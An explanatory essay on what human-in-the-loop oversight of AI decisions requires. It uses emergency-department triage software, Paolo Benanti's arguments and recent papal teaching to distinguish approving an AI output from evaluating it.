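# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI decisions: what it requires of the human

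## What it means to put a human in the loop

A human in the loop is a person who must act before the output of an automated system can take effect. Legislators, hospitals, courts and schools often respond to worries about artificial intelligence (AI) by requiring such a person, such as a judge who reads a risk score before ruling on bail or a teacher who approves a grade that a program proposed. Most of the difficulty with this requirement lies in working out what the person is supposed to do.

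An emergency department is an everyday example. Patients arrive faster than doctors can see them, so a nurse at the front desk sorts them by urgency (triage). US hospitals most often use a five-level scale, from 1 for the sickest to 5 for the least sick. The level affects how patients move through the department, according to *Data-Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (ACEP Now, 2023). Doctors see patients at levels 1 and 2 within minutes, and patients at the low end often go to a separate fast stream. Level 3 patients, who make up 50 to 70 percent of the total, face a long wait and an uncertain course. According to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, the nurse has three to five minutes to put together the complaint, vital signs and medical history.

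Nurses assign the wrong triage level fairly often, even when no computer advises them. ACEP Now cites a study of 5.3 million visits to 21 hospitals in which one patient in three received the wrong level. Of the patients who turned out to need life-stabilizing treatment, only 66 percent had been assigned level 1 or 2.

### From patient data to a recommendation

Some hospitals now use software to help nurses with triage. *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (Johns Hopkins Medicine, 2022) describes the process. The nurse questions the patient and takes vital signs. The program combines these with the patient's health record, estimates the risk of several bad outcomes, and within seconds displays a recommended triage level with an explanation. The nurse then assigns the level.

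*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such system works. It uses machine learning, which fits a statistical model to past cases, to find patterns that link what a nurse records on arrival with what happened to the patient later. For each new patient, the model takes in age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, chief complaint and active medical problems. It produces three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, will need emergency surgery, or will need admission. Cut-offs convert these probabilities into a recommended triage level. A high enough probability of intensive care or surgery leads to a recommendation of level 1 or 2, and the probability of admission sorts the remaining patients into levels 3, 4 and 5.

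Past data cannot settle where the cut-off, or threshold, should lie, because that depends on a judgement about harms. Suppose a hospital counts one missed critical illness as *k* times as bad as one needless escalation, and the model estimates a patient's probability of critical illness as *p*. Escalating is the better choice when *p* × *k* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* exceeds 1/(*k* + 1). If *k* is 9, the threshold is 10 percent. If *k* is 99, it is 1 percent, and the department will see many more false alarms. Somebody chooses *k*, or inherits it from the vendor, before the model is used on patients.

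Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of adult emergency patients and found a score of 0.874 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk. Given a random patient who became critically ill and another who did not, the model would assign the first a higher risk about 87 times in 100. Their scenario modelling projects 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, along with 45 to 120 more false alarms. These projections depend on assumed thresholds, and Ashour and El-Banna do not think good ranking shows that a model is ready for routine use.

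Some systems instead use large language models, which generate text. Sun, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Workflow Efficiency via Speech Recognition and RAG*, propose a triage aid that transcribes the conversation between nurse and patient, retrieves relevant passages from Taiwan's triage guidelines and passes them to a language model. If the model answers in prose, the nurse has to check more than a number. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that open-ended text often has no single correct answer to compare it with and may contain inventions presented as fact.

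### Where a person can stand

The nurse is the most visible person in this arrangement, but many others are involved. Somebody chose the system and somebody accepted its thresholds. A senior nurse may watch the queue, and somebody will hear the complaint of the patient who waited four hours with a burst appendix. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticize regulators for focusing on the individual at the moment of decision and overlooking everyone else.

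Who counts as in the loop also depends on which task the loop covers. In an example from Crootof and colleagues, if the task is only moving an elevator to the requested floor, no human is in the loop now that elevators run without operators. If the task includes deciding where to go, the passenger is in the loop. Triage is ambiguous in the same way, because the nurse takes part in assigning a level but no person takes part in estimating the risk.

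For a given decision, a fairly clear test of the nurse's position is what happens if the nurse does nothing. If the patient has no level until the nurse confirms one, the nurse is *in the loop*. If the software assigns levels by itself while the nurse watches and can change them, the nurse is *on the loop*. If nobody can step in before the level takes effect, people are *out of the loop*.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by their causal roles. The human in the loop is a gate, because the process yields no decision without them, while the human on the loop is a switch, able to redirect a process that would otherwise continue. Baum and Laux cite an older scale of automation on which the two positions are adjacent levels. At one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it gives the human a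 limited time to veto. The scale treats this as one more step towards autonomy, but Baum and Laux think it is a change of kind. The do-nothing test supports them, since a human who does nothing blocks the action at the first level and allows it at the second. It follows that a nurse who confirms every recommendation without reading it is still in the loop, because the process yields no decision without that confirmation.

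Definitions of "in the loop" vary. Crootof and colleagues count anyone able to intervene in a particular decision, including people whom others would place on the loop. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, draw on the European Union's 2019 guidelines and add a *human in command*, who keeps ultimate authority over the system. They place a person in the loop where the stakes are high or moderate, and on the loop where they are low.

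One person can have several oversight roles at once. Baum and Laux imagine a self-driving car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route, but can influence the emergency braking only beforehand, by adjusting how sensitive the brakes are. A hospital can likewise intervene in advance by adjusting the system's thresholds, while a patient is waiting, or in a weekly audit of past cases, which comes too late to help the patients in those cases.

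### How the phrase travelled

The loop was originally a control circuit, in which sensors report the state of a machine, a controller works out a correction, actuators carry it out, and the sensors report again. According to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), one of the earliest pictures of a human in such a loop comes from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who extended the circuit of a remote robot to include a person able to monitor, operate or reprogram it. Simulation engineers use "human in the loop" for exercises in which a live person, such as a pilot in a flight simulator, supplies responses that a program would otherwise have to imitate. By the 1990s, automation researchers were also writing about "out-of-the-loop" performance, the trouble that operators have when they lose track of what the automation is doing.

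Machine-learning researchers used the phrase differently, to describe people helping to train a model. In active learning, for instance, the program selects the examples for which its predictions are least certain, and a person labels them to improve the next version. The labels go back into the model, which makes this a loop, but Wilson and colleagues note that it wasn't designed as oversight. The person labels examples to teach the system, without a patient waiting for a decision.

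In policy, the human in the loop became someone who authorises or checks a decision about somebody else. Saxton (2026), in *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, thinks the phrase moved from machine learning to weapons only in the last year or two, and that it still sounds competent but has lost its specific meaning. The dating is doubtful, since Baum and Laux describe it as having an especially long history in the debate over autonomous weapons. Saxton's examples are good, though. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, at sea since 1980, can detect, track and fire on an incoming missile with no human input, because a person would have two or three seconds to react. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't use the phrase, and instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

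The older meanings are still in use. HIIG's *AI under supervision* (2024), from a Berlin institute for internet research, applies the phrase both to doctors who use AI for a first reading of X-rays and to workers who clean training data. Mitchell and colleagues think the user of an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, inherits roles from three fields. The duty to prevent harm comes from aviation, the duty to authorise consequential actions comes from the weapons debate, and the role of supplying feedback for further training comes from machine learning.

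The feedback to the human was lost along the way. A pilot who moves the controls sees the aircraft respond, but a triage nurse may never learn whether the level assigned to a patient was right. Wilson and colleagues conclude that decision systems contain no real loop, and that the phrase mostly helps vendors and commentators make a product sound safe, which they call "humanwashing". They also note a second, everyday meaning, in which keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping them informed, with the expectation that they will not normally need to act. Their criticism applies more to the use of the phrase as reassurance than to the gate that Baum and Laux describe, which needs no feedback, only a process that cannot continue without the person.

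### What the person is for

Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles a human in the loop might play, and observe that policymakers rarely say which one they have in mind.

The obvious reason to put a human in the loop is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system that accused people of benefit fraud and began taking their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. A later audit found that 93 percent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a person had reviewed the case. If the two groups of cases were alike, this suggests that human review greatly reduced the error rate. Even so, reviewers let through many false accusations.

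Adapting a rule to an unusual case is a separate job from correcting mistakes, because the system may not have made one. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The assumption is sensible for nearly everyone but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A doctor who knows the patient can adjust the estimate.

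Other purposes have less to do with accuracy. Someone who is turned away or made to wait may want a person to hear their side and give reasons, and some people believe that letting a machine decide a serious matter offends human dignity even when the decision is correct. An institution may want someone to be responsible if things go wrong, and it may want people to accept the system. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, and they suspect that many humans in the loop are there mainly to signal that something has been done. A human may also be there to slow a process down, take over when it fails, or preserve a job.

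An arrangement that serves one of these purposes can fail at another. Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, compared nurses with a model at predicting which emergency patients would need admission. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* that the study covered more than 500 nurses and nearly 50,000 visits at seven hospitals. The nurses were right 81.6 percent of the time and the model 85.4 percent, according to a summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service, and adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve on the model alone. This suggests that a nurse adds little as a routine check on this forecast. The study did not test whether nurses can explain a delay to a frightened patient or spot the rare case in which the model has gone badly wrong.

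Someone who audits a month of triage records may find an error that no single nurse could have seen, but may still leave the patient in the waiting room with nobody to talk to.

Making someone responsible for a decision also does not ensure that they will correct the AI's errors. Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, surveyed 162 nurses at nine Shanghai hospitals that use AI triage. The nurses may accept, question or override the recommended level, and they are responsible for the final decision either way. Those who felt able to challenge the system without fear of blame tended to view it more favourably. The survey measured attitudes and did not count overrides, but it raises the possibility that a hospital could make nurses responsible for every triage level and still leave them afraid to change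 one.

Careful review also conflicts with speed. At the three departments that Levin and colleagues studied, the median visit was 19 minutes shorter after the tool arrived, and they attribute about 16 of those minutes to the tool. Levin helped develop the Johns Hopkins system and works for a diagnostics company, so an independent replication would be welcome. If the gain is real, the hospital has a reason to keep visits short, and a nurse who stops to examine each recommendation uses up some of the time saved.

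Putting a person in the loop does not by itself ensure effective oversight. According to HIIG, Dutch tax authorities combined an AI system with human oversight and still wrongly asked more than 20,000 parents to repay childcare benefits. Crootof and colleagues deliberately define the human in the loop broadly enough to include people who can do no good there. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses "oversight" more strictly, excluding approval given as a matter of routine. By these definitions, a nurse near the end of a shift who confirms each level the moment it appears on the screen is a human in the loop but provides no oversight. Whether the hospital has oversight depends on what the nurse knows, can do and is accountable for.

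## Benanti's argument for keeping people in the decision

Paolo Benanti is an Italian moral theologian and Franciscan friar who argues that people should stay involved in decisions that AI systems help make. He advised Pope Francis on AI and, according to Tews (2025) in *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, has also advised Francis's successor. According to the news site Zeale, he chairs an Italian government commission on AI and information and used to sit on the United Nations Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. He studied engineering before theology.

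Benanti makes his case in *Human in the Loop* (2022), a short book in Italian, and in interviews before and after its publication. Taken together, they argue roughly that people stop noticing the tools they use every day, so they will not notice how AI shapes their choices unless somebody points it out. Benanti also argues that machines find patterns in data without understanding them or evaluating whether acting on them is right, that many human choices have more than one defensible answer, and that a program harmless in one job can be dangerous in another. He concludes that people must stay involved, and he proposes a kind of machine that asks a person for help when it is unsure.

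### Tools that people stop noticing

The book starts from a view of human nature. The philosopher Arnold Gehlen described humans as deficient animals, which lack specialized organs and survive only by making tools. Benanti thinks this account is incomplete. A student who takes notes in a lecture can't remember all of it, but the student is also taking in more than any memory could hold, and the notebook lets the student keep that extra material and pass it on. Benanti calls this a surplus. On both views, people have always dealt with the world through tools, which Benanti calls the "techno-human condition" in a passage that the Lucy Family Institute's *RISE AI Conference* quotes.

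Benanti explains how tools disappear from view with a story made famous by the novelist David Foster Wallace. An old fish asks two young fish how the water is, and one of the young fish asks the other what water is. People notice what is unusual and stop noticing what is always there. In his book, Benanti asks what will happen to people and society if they stop noticing AI in this way.

In an interview about the book, Benanti gave Terzano (2022) the example of an online bookshop that classifies its customers by their clicks and suggests more titles. When a company uses a predictive algorithm on people, the forecast helps to produce the behaviour, whereas forecasting an engine's breakdown has no effect on the engine. Triage works like this to some extent. If a patient waits for three hours because a model estimated that waiting was safe, the wait becomes part of what happened to the patient.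 Benanti adds that a program trained on prejudiced choices reproduces the prejudice day and night.

All of this is plausible, but it also applies to the reviewer. A nurse who sees a recommended triage level dozens of times a shift is like the young fish. If people stop noticing a tool once they are used to it, having someone work beside it for a year is a weak remedy. The fish story better supports bringing in an outsider periodically to look at the system with fresh eyes.

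### Patterns without understanding

Benanti's central claim about machines is that they find correlations in enormous amounts of data but lack the understanding and moral reflection that people bring to a decision. Two quantities are correlated when they tend to vary together, whether or not one causes the other. In the book, he describes how people seeking knowledge have shifted from looking for causes to accepting any correlation that predicts well enough, and he warns that some of these correlations are spurious.

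Benanti gave Navalpotro (2026, *Paolo Benanti*) an example. Suppose engineers train a self-driving car on records of how people drive in Madrid. The car learns to stop at red lights, as the engineers want. But children are harder to see than adults, so drivers notice them later, and the car might learn that pattern too and fail to brake for children. Nobody intended this, and nobody could have read all the data to rule it out. In the data, both patterns are just regularities in how people drive, but anyone shown them would know at once that the first is a rule to follow and the second is a human weakness to correct.

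Engineers can fix a fault like this once they know of it, though, and Benanti's point is becoming weaker as a general claim about performance. AI systems in 2026 outperform people at many tasks. The Mount Sinai model, for example, forecast admissions better than the emergency nurses did. In SIR's interview *Algor-ethics to ensure that machines remain at the service of man*, given soon after he joined an Italian government expert group, Benanti described AI as a very specific form of intelligence for very specific tasks, and compared working with it to working with a rescue dog. That description no longer fits well, now that one model can write software, summarise a patient's history and discuss a moral dilemma. People still dispute whether such a model understands any of it, but a patient gains little from a nurse's better understanding if the nurse gets the triage level wrong more often.

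Cox (2026), writing in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, describes a general form of this objection, which she calls the Better Decision Argument. According to this argument, principles that seem to give people a right to a human decision give them only a right to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. On this view, a hospital wrongs its patients if it keeps a nurse in charge of triage when a machine would be more accurate. A common reply is that people can explain their decisions and opaque machines cannot. Cox doubts this reply because human judges sometimes do not know what they ought to do either.

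Benanti's claim holds only if it rests on something that better performance would not change. The best candidate is the position a person occupies. A nurse who makes somebody wait owes them an explanation, can apologise, can lose a licence, and may be a patient in the same corridor next year. A program can print a reason for its output, even a good one, but it has broken no duty if the reason is bad. Benanti comes close to this when he asks who is responsible if the car hits the child. The owner was not driving, and Benanti sees no easy answer in the manufacturer or the software engineer. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for harms like this, for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

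This version of the argument gives a reason to want someone who is accountable for a decision, however accurate the machine becomes, but no reason to expect that person to improve the decision. It also does not show that the person has to act when the decision is made. A hospital's medical director could be accountable for every triage level the software assigns without seeing any of them.

### When two doctors disagree

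When two doctors recommend different treatments for the same complaint, Benanti holds that both may be right. In Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *Artificial intelligence changes the way we do all things* (2020), he said that in a large area of human choice, several solutions seem to achieve the good that people can understand and reach at that moment. His other example in the interview is a self-driving car that cannot avoid hitting someone. He said that Germany values the pedestrian's life and the passenger's life equally, while the position in the United States is less clear. The book discusses the same sort of dilemma through the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asks people whom such a car should spare.

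This supports the case for human involvement because it means that accurate predictions can't settle every decision. For example, a man with a slow-growing prostate cancer could have surgery now or have doctors monitor the tumour. A model might predict the results of both options better than any urologist, but the choice would still depend on how much he minds the side effects of surgery and how well he could live with an untreated cancer.

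However, doctors also disagree because one of them has made a mistake. The triage errors that ACEP Now reports, for instance, are not alternative ways of achieving the good. To an outsider, a mistake and a difference in values can look the same, since in both cases two trained people have reached different conclusions.

Benanti's argument also omits a premise it needs, that it matters who chooses. Without it, there is no reason to involve a person when both plans are defensible, since a machine would pick a defensible plan either way. The premise seems right in the cancer case, but there the patient ought to choose, not the doctor who reviews the software's output. In triage, patients cannot each choose their own place in the queue. The value judgement is in setting the threshold, which the hospital, or perhaps the public, should do before anyone arrives.

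A better reason to worry about machines here is uniformity. A patient who doubts one doctor can ask another, but if every hospital buys the same model, the second opinion will match the first. The Oxford philosopher Harcourt, in *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, suggests that variety in people's views of how to live may be good in itself, and he is drawn to ways of organising AI that prevent any one set of voices from dominating. That would keep the opinions of Benanti's two doctors independent, but it requires a choice of systems as much as a person to check each one.

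### Coffee beans and patients

Benanti's most useful example is a coffee factory. Workers used to sort the beans by hand, because one mouldy bean can spoil the taste of the others. A factory can now use deep learning, a method in which a many-layered network finds its own patterns in the data, but nobody can fully explain why it rejects a given bean. This hardly matters, because at worst the factory throws away some good coffee, which may still cost less than paying people to sort it. But Benanti told Navalpotro that the same algorithm could choose which patient goes first in an emergency room.

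He concludes that the difficulty lies in where a society uses algorithms, and he calls dividing functions between people and algorithms a problem of social justice. The example is a stronger argument than the claim about understanding because it doesn't depend on what machines will never be able to do. It also explains why nobody demands a human in the loop for sorting coffee. The factory owner who saves money on sorting also bears the loss when the sorter makes a mistake. When a hospital saves time in the emergency room, it is the patient who suffers from a mistake, which may be irreversible. The patient may also want to know the reason for the decision.

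However, high stakes do not automatically favour a human decision. The Navy's Phalanx gun fires without waiting for a human decision because a person would be too slow. The more serious the possible harm, the stronger the reason to use whatever makes the fewest mistakes, so the Better Decision Argument is stronger in the emergency room than in the factory.

The coffee bean example also supports a different conclusion from the one in the title of Benanti's book. It shows that people should decide which jobs to give to machines, which Kandikatla and Radeljić would call a human in command. A hospital board could consider the matter carefully, consult patients, and then let the software run the queue alone. To argue for a nurse at every decision, Benanti would have to add that some cases will go wrong in ways that no board can foresee, or that each patient is owed a person who will answer for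 the decision at the time. Both claims are reasonable, but neither follows from the example.

### A machine that asks when in doubt

Benanti's practical proposal belongs to what he calls algorethics, from "algorithm" and "ethics". He told SIR that machines make decisions based on numerical values, so somebody must turn ethical values into a form that machines can process. Algorethics would consist of tables of values, principles and norms in the language of machines. The University of Notre Dame (2024), which hosted a talk by Benanti, uses the word more loosely, for the study of the ethical implications of technologies, especially AI, with a focus on transparency and bias. That study does not require building anything into a machine.

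Benanti's suggestion to SIR was to "insinuate" a kind of uncertainty into the machine. When uncertain, the machine would refer its decision to a person for validation, and the two would look for the best solution together. He gave no technical details, but engineers already build similar systems. A program that sorts cases can attach a probability to each output. It might handle a case itself if it rates a patient as 97 percent likely to go home the same day, but pass the case to a person if the figure is 52 percent. The hospital sets how confident the program must be to decide without a person.

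For example, a program might handle 1,000 cases and make 40 errors. If the hospital sends the 100 least certain cases to a reviewer, those cases might include 25 of the errors.

| Cases | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the reviewer | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| Handled by the program alone | 900 | 15 | 1.7% |
| All cases | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |

This is a good use of the reviewer's time. A random 100 cases would have contained about four errors, and sorting by certainty gives the reviewer more than six times as many. It probably also helps the reviewer stay attentive, since one case in four is wrong instead of one in 25.

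But the other 15 errors take effect without anyone looking at them. Even a perfect reviewer could only reduce the total from 40 to 15. A more realistic one might correct 20 of the 25 errors and wrongly change three correct outputs, leaving 23 errors.

The errors that get through may also be the ones that most needed a person to catch them. A program usually assigns high confidence to a case that resembles many earlier ones. It will therefore give a wrong answer with high confidence when a patient has a rare disease that looks like a common, harmless one. It might do the same for a Jehovah's Witness if its treatment estimate assumes that transfusions are available, because nothing in the data marks the case as unusual. Benanti's machine requests human help when its own data are ambiguous, but it cannot detect that someone in the room knows something the data leave out.

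The reviewer is in the loop for only 100 of the 1,000 cases, so unless someone else is watching the rest, Benanti's design takes people out of most decisions. That may be the best use of scarce attention, but it is odd for a book called *Human in the Loop*.

A hospital could reduce the problem by also sending the reviewer a random sample of the confident cases. A sample of 90 from the 900 would contain one or two errors on average, so few patients would benefit directly. After ten such samples, though, the reviewer would have seen about 15 confident errors, enough to estimate roughly how common they are and perhaps to guess what causes them.

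Random checks do not address the deeper problem that a program's uncertainty differs from moral doubt. *Speculations on Uncertainty and Humane Algorithms* (2024), a similar proposal, ties the control that people can cede to an algorithm to how the algorithm handles uncertainty, and considers whether an output is both empirically and morally correct. A confidence score bears only on the empirical part. A model may assign a 99 percent probability to a patient not needing intensive care, but that does not show whether it is fair to leave the patient in a corridor until midnight. Benanti seems to have moral doubt in mind, since he wants the machine to consult the person as the bearer of an ethical code, but probabilities alone would not prompt it to do so.

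The hospital might do better with fixed rules that require a person for every child, every patient who refuses treatment and every decision to restrain someone, however confident the program is. This comes closer to Benanti's tables of norms, but somebody would have to write the list in advance and could leave out the case that matters. Harcourt also worries that the people writing any ethical code for AI can reach a consensus on something bad or trivial.

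Benanti did not tell SIR what a person has to do to validate a decision. If the reviewer in the example confirmed all 100 cases, a person would have answered the machine's request each time, but all 40 errors would remain.

### Whether the argument needs a theology

Benanti is a priest, and his idea of a human surplus leads towards religion. He sees cave paintings and burial rites as early signs that people reach beyond what they need to survive, and he describes the human being as spiritual. A reader who believes none of this might wonder how much of his argument still holds.

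Most of Benanti's argument does not depend on theology. People stop noticing familiar tools for psychological reasons. Atheists can recognise that two treatment plans may both be reasonable, and that sorting patients is unlike sorting beans. Benanti can also make the case in secular terms. According to the Pirelli Foundation's *The dignity of man in the face of machines*, his 2025 book *L'uomo è un algoritmo?* calls for a "humanist bias" in the use of AI and treats human dignity as a threshold below which life in society must not fall. Theology matters most to the claim that people have something machines lack.

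Harcourt thinks this claim doesn't need it either. He draws on the philosopher Cora Diamond, who observed that people's reasons for not eating one another differ in kind from any reasons against eating animals. If the objection were only to killing, eating people who had already died would be acceptable, and nobody thinks it is. People also give one another names instead of numbers, and treat a dead body with solemnity even though its intelligence is gone. Harcourt believes that these responses come first, and that religions and ethical theories are attempts to define them more precisely. Pope Leo XIV takes the opposite view. In remarks that appear in USCCB's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough*, he said that an exclusively ethical approach to AI is not enough and that theology must supply an account of what a human being is.

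Harcourt makes a good case that the claim that humans are special doesn't depend on theology. But his examples concern how people should be treated, and Benanti needs to show who should decide. Someone could agree with Harcourt entirely and still let an accurate program set the triage level, as long as a kind nurse explained it afterwards. The two questions can be connected, since deciding about people is one way of treating them. If nobody has looked at a patient, and the patient's place in the queue depends entirely on features shared with thousands of strangers, the patient has been treated rather like a number. This supports having a person attend to the patient at some point, but it is weaker support for having that person make the decision.

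Harcourt also offers a more practical reason, which doesn't depend on theology. He writes that people who defer too much to AI lose the ability to judge for themselves, even where an uncritical human remains in the loop. A hospital might therefore want nurses to keep making triage decisions to preserve their skills. But if the software is more accurate than the nurses, today's patients bear some extra risk so that nurses can still make those decisions when the software fails.

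Theology mainly adds firmness to the secular version. If human dignity comes from God, no gain in accuracy can outweigh it and no change in public feeling can remove it. Harcourt grounds dignity in responses he considers part of human biology, but he admits that hostile ideologies can weaken people's recognition of one another's specialness. People might also get used to being sorted by machines, as Benanti's fish got used to water.

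### From Benanti's proposal to papal teaching

In Decode39's *The AI encyclical is a compass for the unknown*, Benanti traces the stages by which his theme entered official Catholic teaching. In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The Call introduced algorethics, along with principles such as transparency, responsibility and impartiality. Benanti contributed to the later work as scientific director of the RenAIssance Foundation, which Francis set up for it.

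In January 2023, Francis told an interfaith gathering for the Rome Call that it was unacceptable to entrust a decision about someone's life and future to an algorithm, as reported in L'Osservatore Romano's *The life and future of a human being must not be left* (2023). Taken literally, this prohibits leaving the 900 cases in the example above unreviewed, at least if they concern emergency patients.

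*Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, supplied the philosophy. According to Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas*, it holds that intelligence in its fullest sense includes a moral and spiritual openness to truth, and that no algorithm can replace human discernment. This is a stronger form of Benanti's claim about understanding. No benchmark result could refute it, because no test score could satisfy its definition of intelligence. For the same reason, it will not persuade anyone who only wants to know whether the nurse or the model makes fewer mistakes.

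Leo XIV gave the subject papal authority in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a teaching letter of May 2026. He drew on it in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), his address of 30 October 2026 to a meeting on AI organised by the same academy. He said that the future of AI depends on human choices, so people have a responsibility to guide its applications, change them and sometimes refuse them. Quoting the encyclical, he added that AI systems have no body and no experience, and do not know from within what friendship, work or responsibility means.

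Leo objects to proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personality, because this could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people to deal with a faceless entity. Benanti had been more tentative when SIR asked him about a European proposal for "electronic personality". He reported the argument that legal personality would make robots insurable and so guarantee compensation, and the counter-argument that it would free manufacturers from responsibility, but said only that the traditional categories were no longer sufficient. Leo's objection gives the claim about machines the support it needs, because the objection would hold even if the machine made no more mistakes than a person.

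Leo's examples of selection by algorithm are a list of suspects and a border-control database. He said that a person entered in either risks being reduced to a piece of data, and that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain subject to human control that is "efficace, informato e responsabile" (effective, informed and responsible).

This standard is more demanding than Benanti's request for validation. A border officer who sees that a traveller's name is flagged, but not why, may be able to wave the traveller through and still lack the information to decide well. An officer who knows the reason but cannot change the list is informed but lacks effective control. It is less clear whether Leo requires someone to examine every case. The Italian *controllo* can mean either control or checking, and a hospital might argue that it controls its triage software by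 setting thresholds and auditing the results. The word "always" counts against that reading, but the end of the address gives it some support, because Leo called there for independent supervision, clear mechanisms of responsibility and remedies for harm, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about how AI is developed and used.

Benanti also thinks appeals to conscience are not enough. He told Terzano in 2022 that ethics also needs laws as fixed points of reference. Italy passed its AI law three years later.

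## The difference between approving an output and evaluating it

Benanti wants machines to refer uncertain decisions to a person for validation, which can mean either approval or evaluation. *Approval* means letting an output take effect, whether or not anyone has examined its merits. *Evaluation* means judging an output on grounds the reviewer can state, with a real possibility of rejecting it. A nurse who clicks "confirm" beneath a recommended triage level has approved it. The nurse has also evaluated it if they checked signs of the patient's urgency, such as breathing or colour, and would have chosen another level if those signs had been worse.

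The grounds have to concern this particular output. A nurse who thinks "the software is usually right" may have a good reason to confirm, but is deferring to a reliable source. The same reason applies to every patient and would lead the nurse to accept the wrong levels along with the right ones. The reviewer also has to be able to state the grounds, which can be hard because an experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before being able to say how. The requirement is still worth keeping, since nobody can challenge unspoken grounds, and a simple observation such as "He was grey and couldn't finish a sentence" meets it.

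Rejection is a real possibility only if the hospital lets the nurse change the level and the nurse is willing to do so when the evidence supports it. Someone who would confirm whatever appeared on the screen is not evaluating it, even if the screen also has a "change" button.

### Reviewers who never say no

Suppose a nurse examines a patient, writes down triage level 3, and only then looks at the software's recommendation, which is also 3. This still counts as evaluation, because the nurse would have rejected a recommendation of 5. Evaluation therefore doesn't require an override, nor does it guarantee a correct answer. If the nurse and the software rely on the same faulty blood-pressure reading, both can reach the same wrong level.

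If triage software were never wrong, a nurse who examined every patient and was ready to object to a wrong level would be evaluating every output without ever improving one. A colleague who clicked "confirm" without looking would leave the same records. The difference between them would start to matter if an update made the software fallible. Somebody would also have to check the outputs for anyone to know that the software was never wrong.

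*De la pantomime du contrôle humain* (Guillaud, 2026) retells a story by the researcher Antonio Aloisi, who was on standby for a flight that the airline's algorithm had overbooked. The two free seats went to the first two people on the waiting list, regardless of anyone's circumstances, and the staff had almost no discretion to change this. A gate agent who knew that the third passenger was travelling to a funeral might still have been able only to announce the result. The agent did not evaluate the decision, because the agent could not reject it. The agent probably did not even approve it, since the seats would presumably have gone to the same people without the agent's consent.

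The passengers, however, saw a person at a desk who seemed to be in charge. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) distinguish between apparent and actual human involvement, which gives four combinations. They count a person as involved only if that person meaningfully influences individual cases, a stricter test than whether the process would stop without them.

| | A person influences the outcome | No person influences the outcome |
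|---|---|---|
| **A person seems to** | *Manifest humanity*: a judge hears a case | *Skeuomorphic humanity*: a clerk at a motor vehicle office rejects a form and has no authority to make exceptions |
| **No person seems to** | *Faux automation*: workers in Colombia steer a delivery robot around a Californian campus | *Full automation*: a lottery |

A skeuomorph is a design feature that has outlived its function, such as the shutter click on a phone camera. The clerk and the gate agent are human versions of it. Some people want a human present for its own sake. Patients may prefer to hear a grave prognosis from a person, even one who had no part in reaching it. The harm comes when people wrongly believe that the human in front of them can change the decision. A driver may spend an hour pleading with the clerk when only somebody else could change it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues add that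 the public can't sensibly debate whether to automate a task if it can't tell who or what is doing it now.

According to Guillaud, Aloisi says regulators like to require a person because an auditor can easily tick a box to record that somebody was present. Showing that the person had any control is much harder.

### What a reviewer needs in order to evaluate

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They conclude that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

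*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Even an alert, knowledgeable and conscientious nurse lacks it if she corrects a triage level on a tablet but the waiting-room queue keeps using the software's original number. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, like a stop button that doesn't work. Committees can lack causal power too. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

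From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this. Sterz and colleagues distinguish a pseudo-option from one that is real but unattractive, and an override that angers a manager could be either. The EDPS restates the four conditions with "agency" in place of self-control, and stresses that operators must not fear the consequences of an override. This version addresses the pressure from Polish managers but leaves out overseers who are too tired to think.

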